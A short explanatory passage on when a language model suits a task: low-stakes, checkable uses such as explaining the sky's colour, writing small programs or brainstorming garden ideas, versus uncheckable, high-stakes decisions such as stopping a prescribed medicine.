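A language model is well suited to explaining why the sky is blue, since a mistake does little harm and the user can check the answer in any encyclopedia. It is also suited to writing a short program, if the user can run it safely and see whether it works. A gardener can ask it for community garden ideas and reject the bad ones, but she should confirm which plants are poisonous before children visit. A model is a poor way to decide whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine, because the patient can't easily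 check the answer and a mistake could injure her. She could still use it to work out what to ask her doctor.
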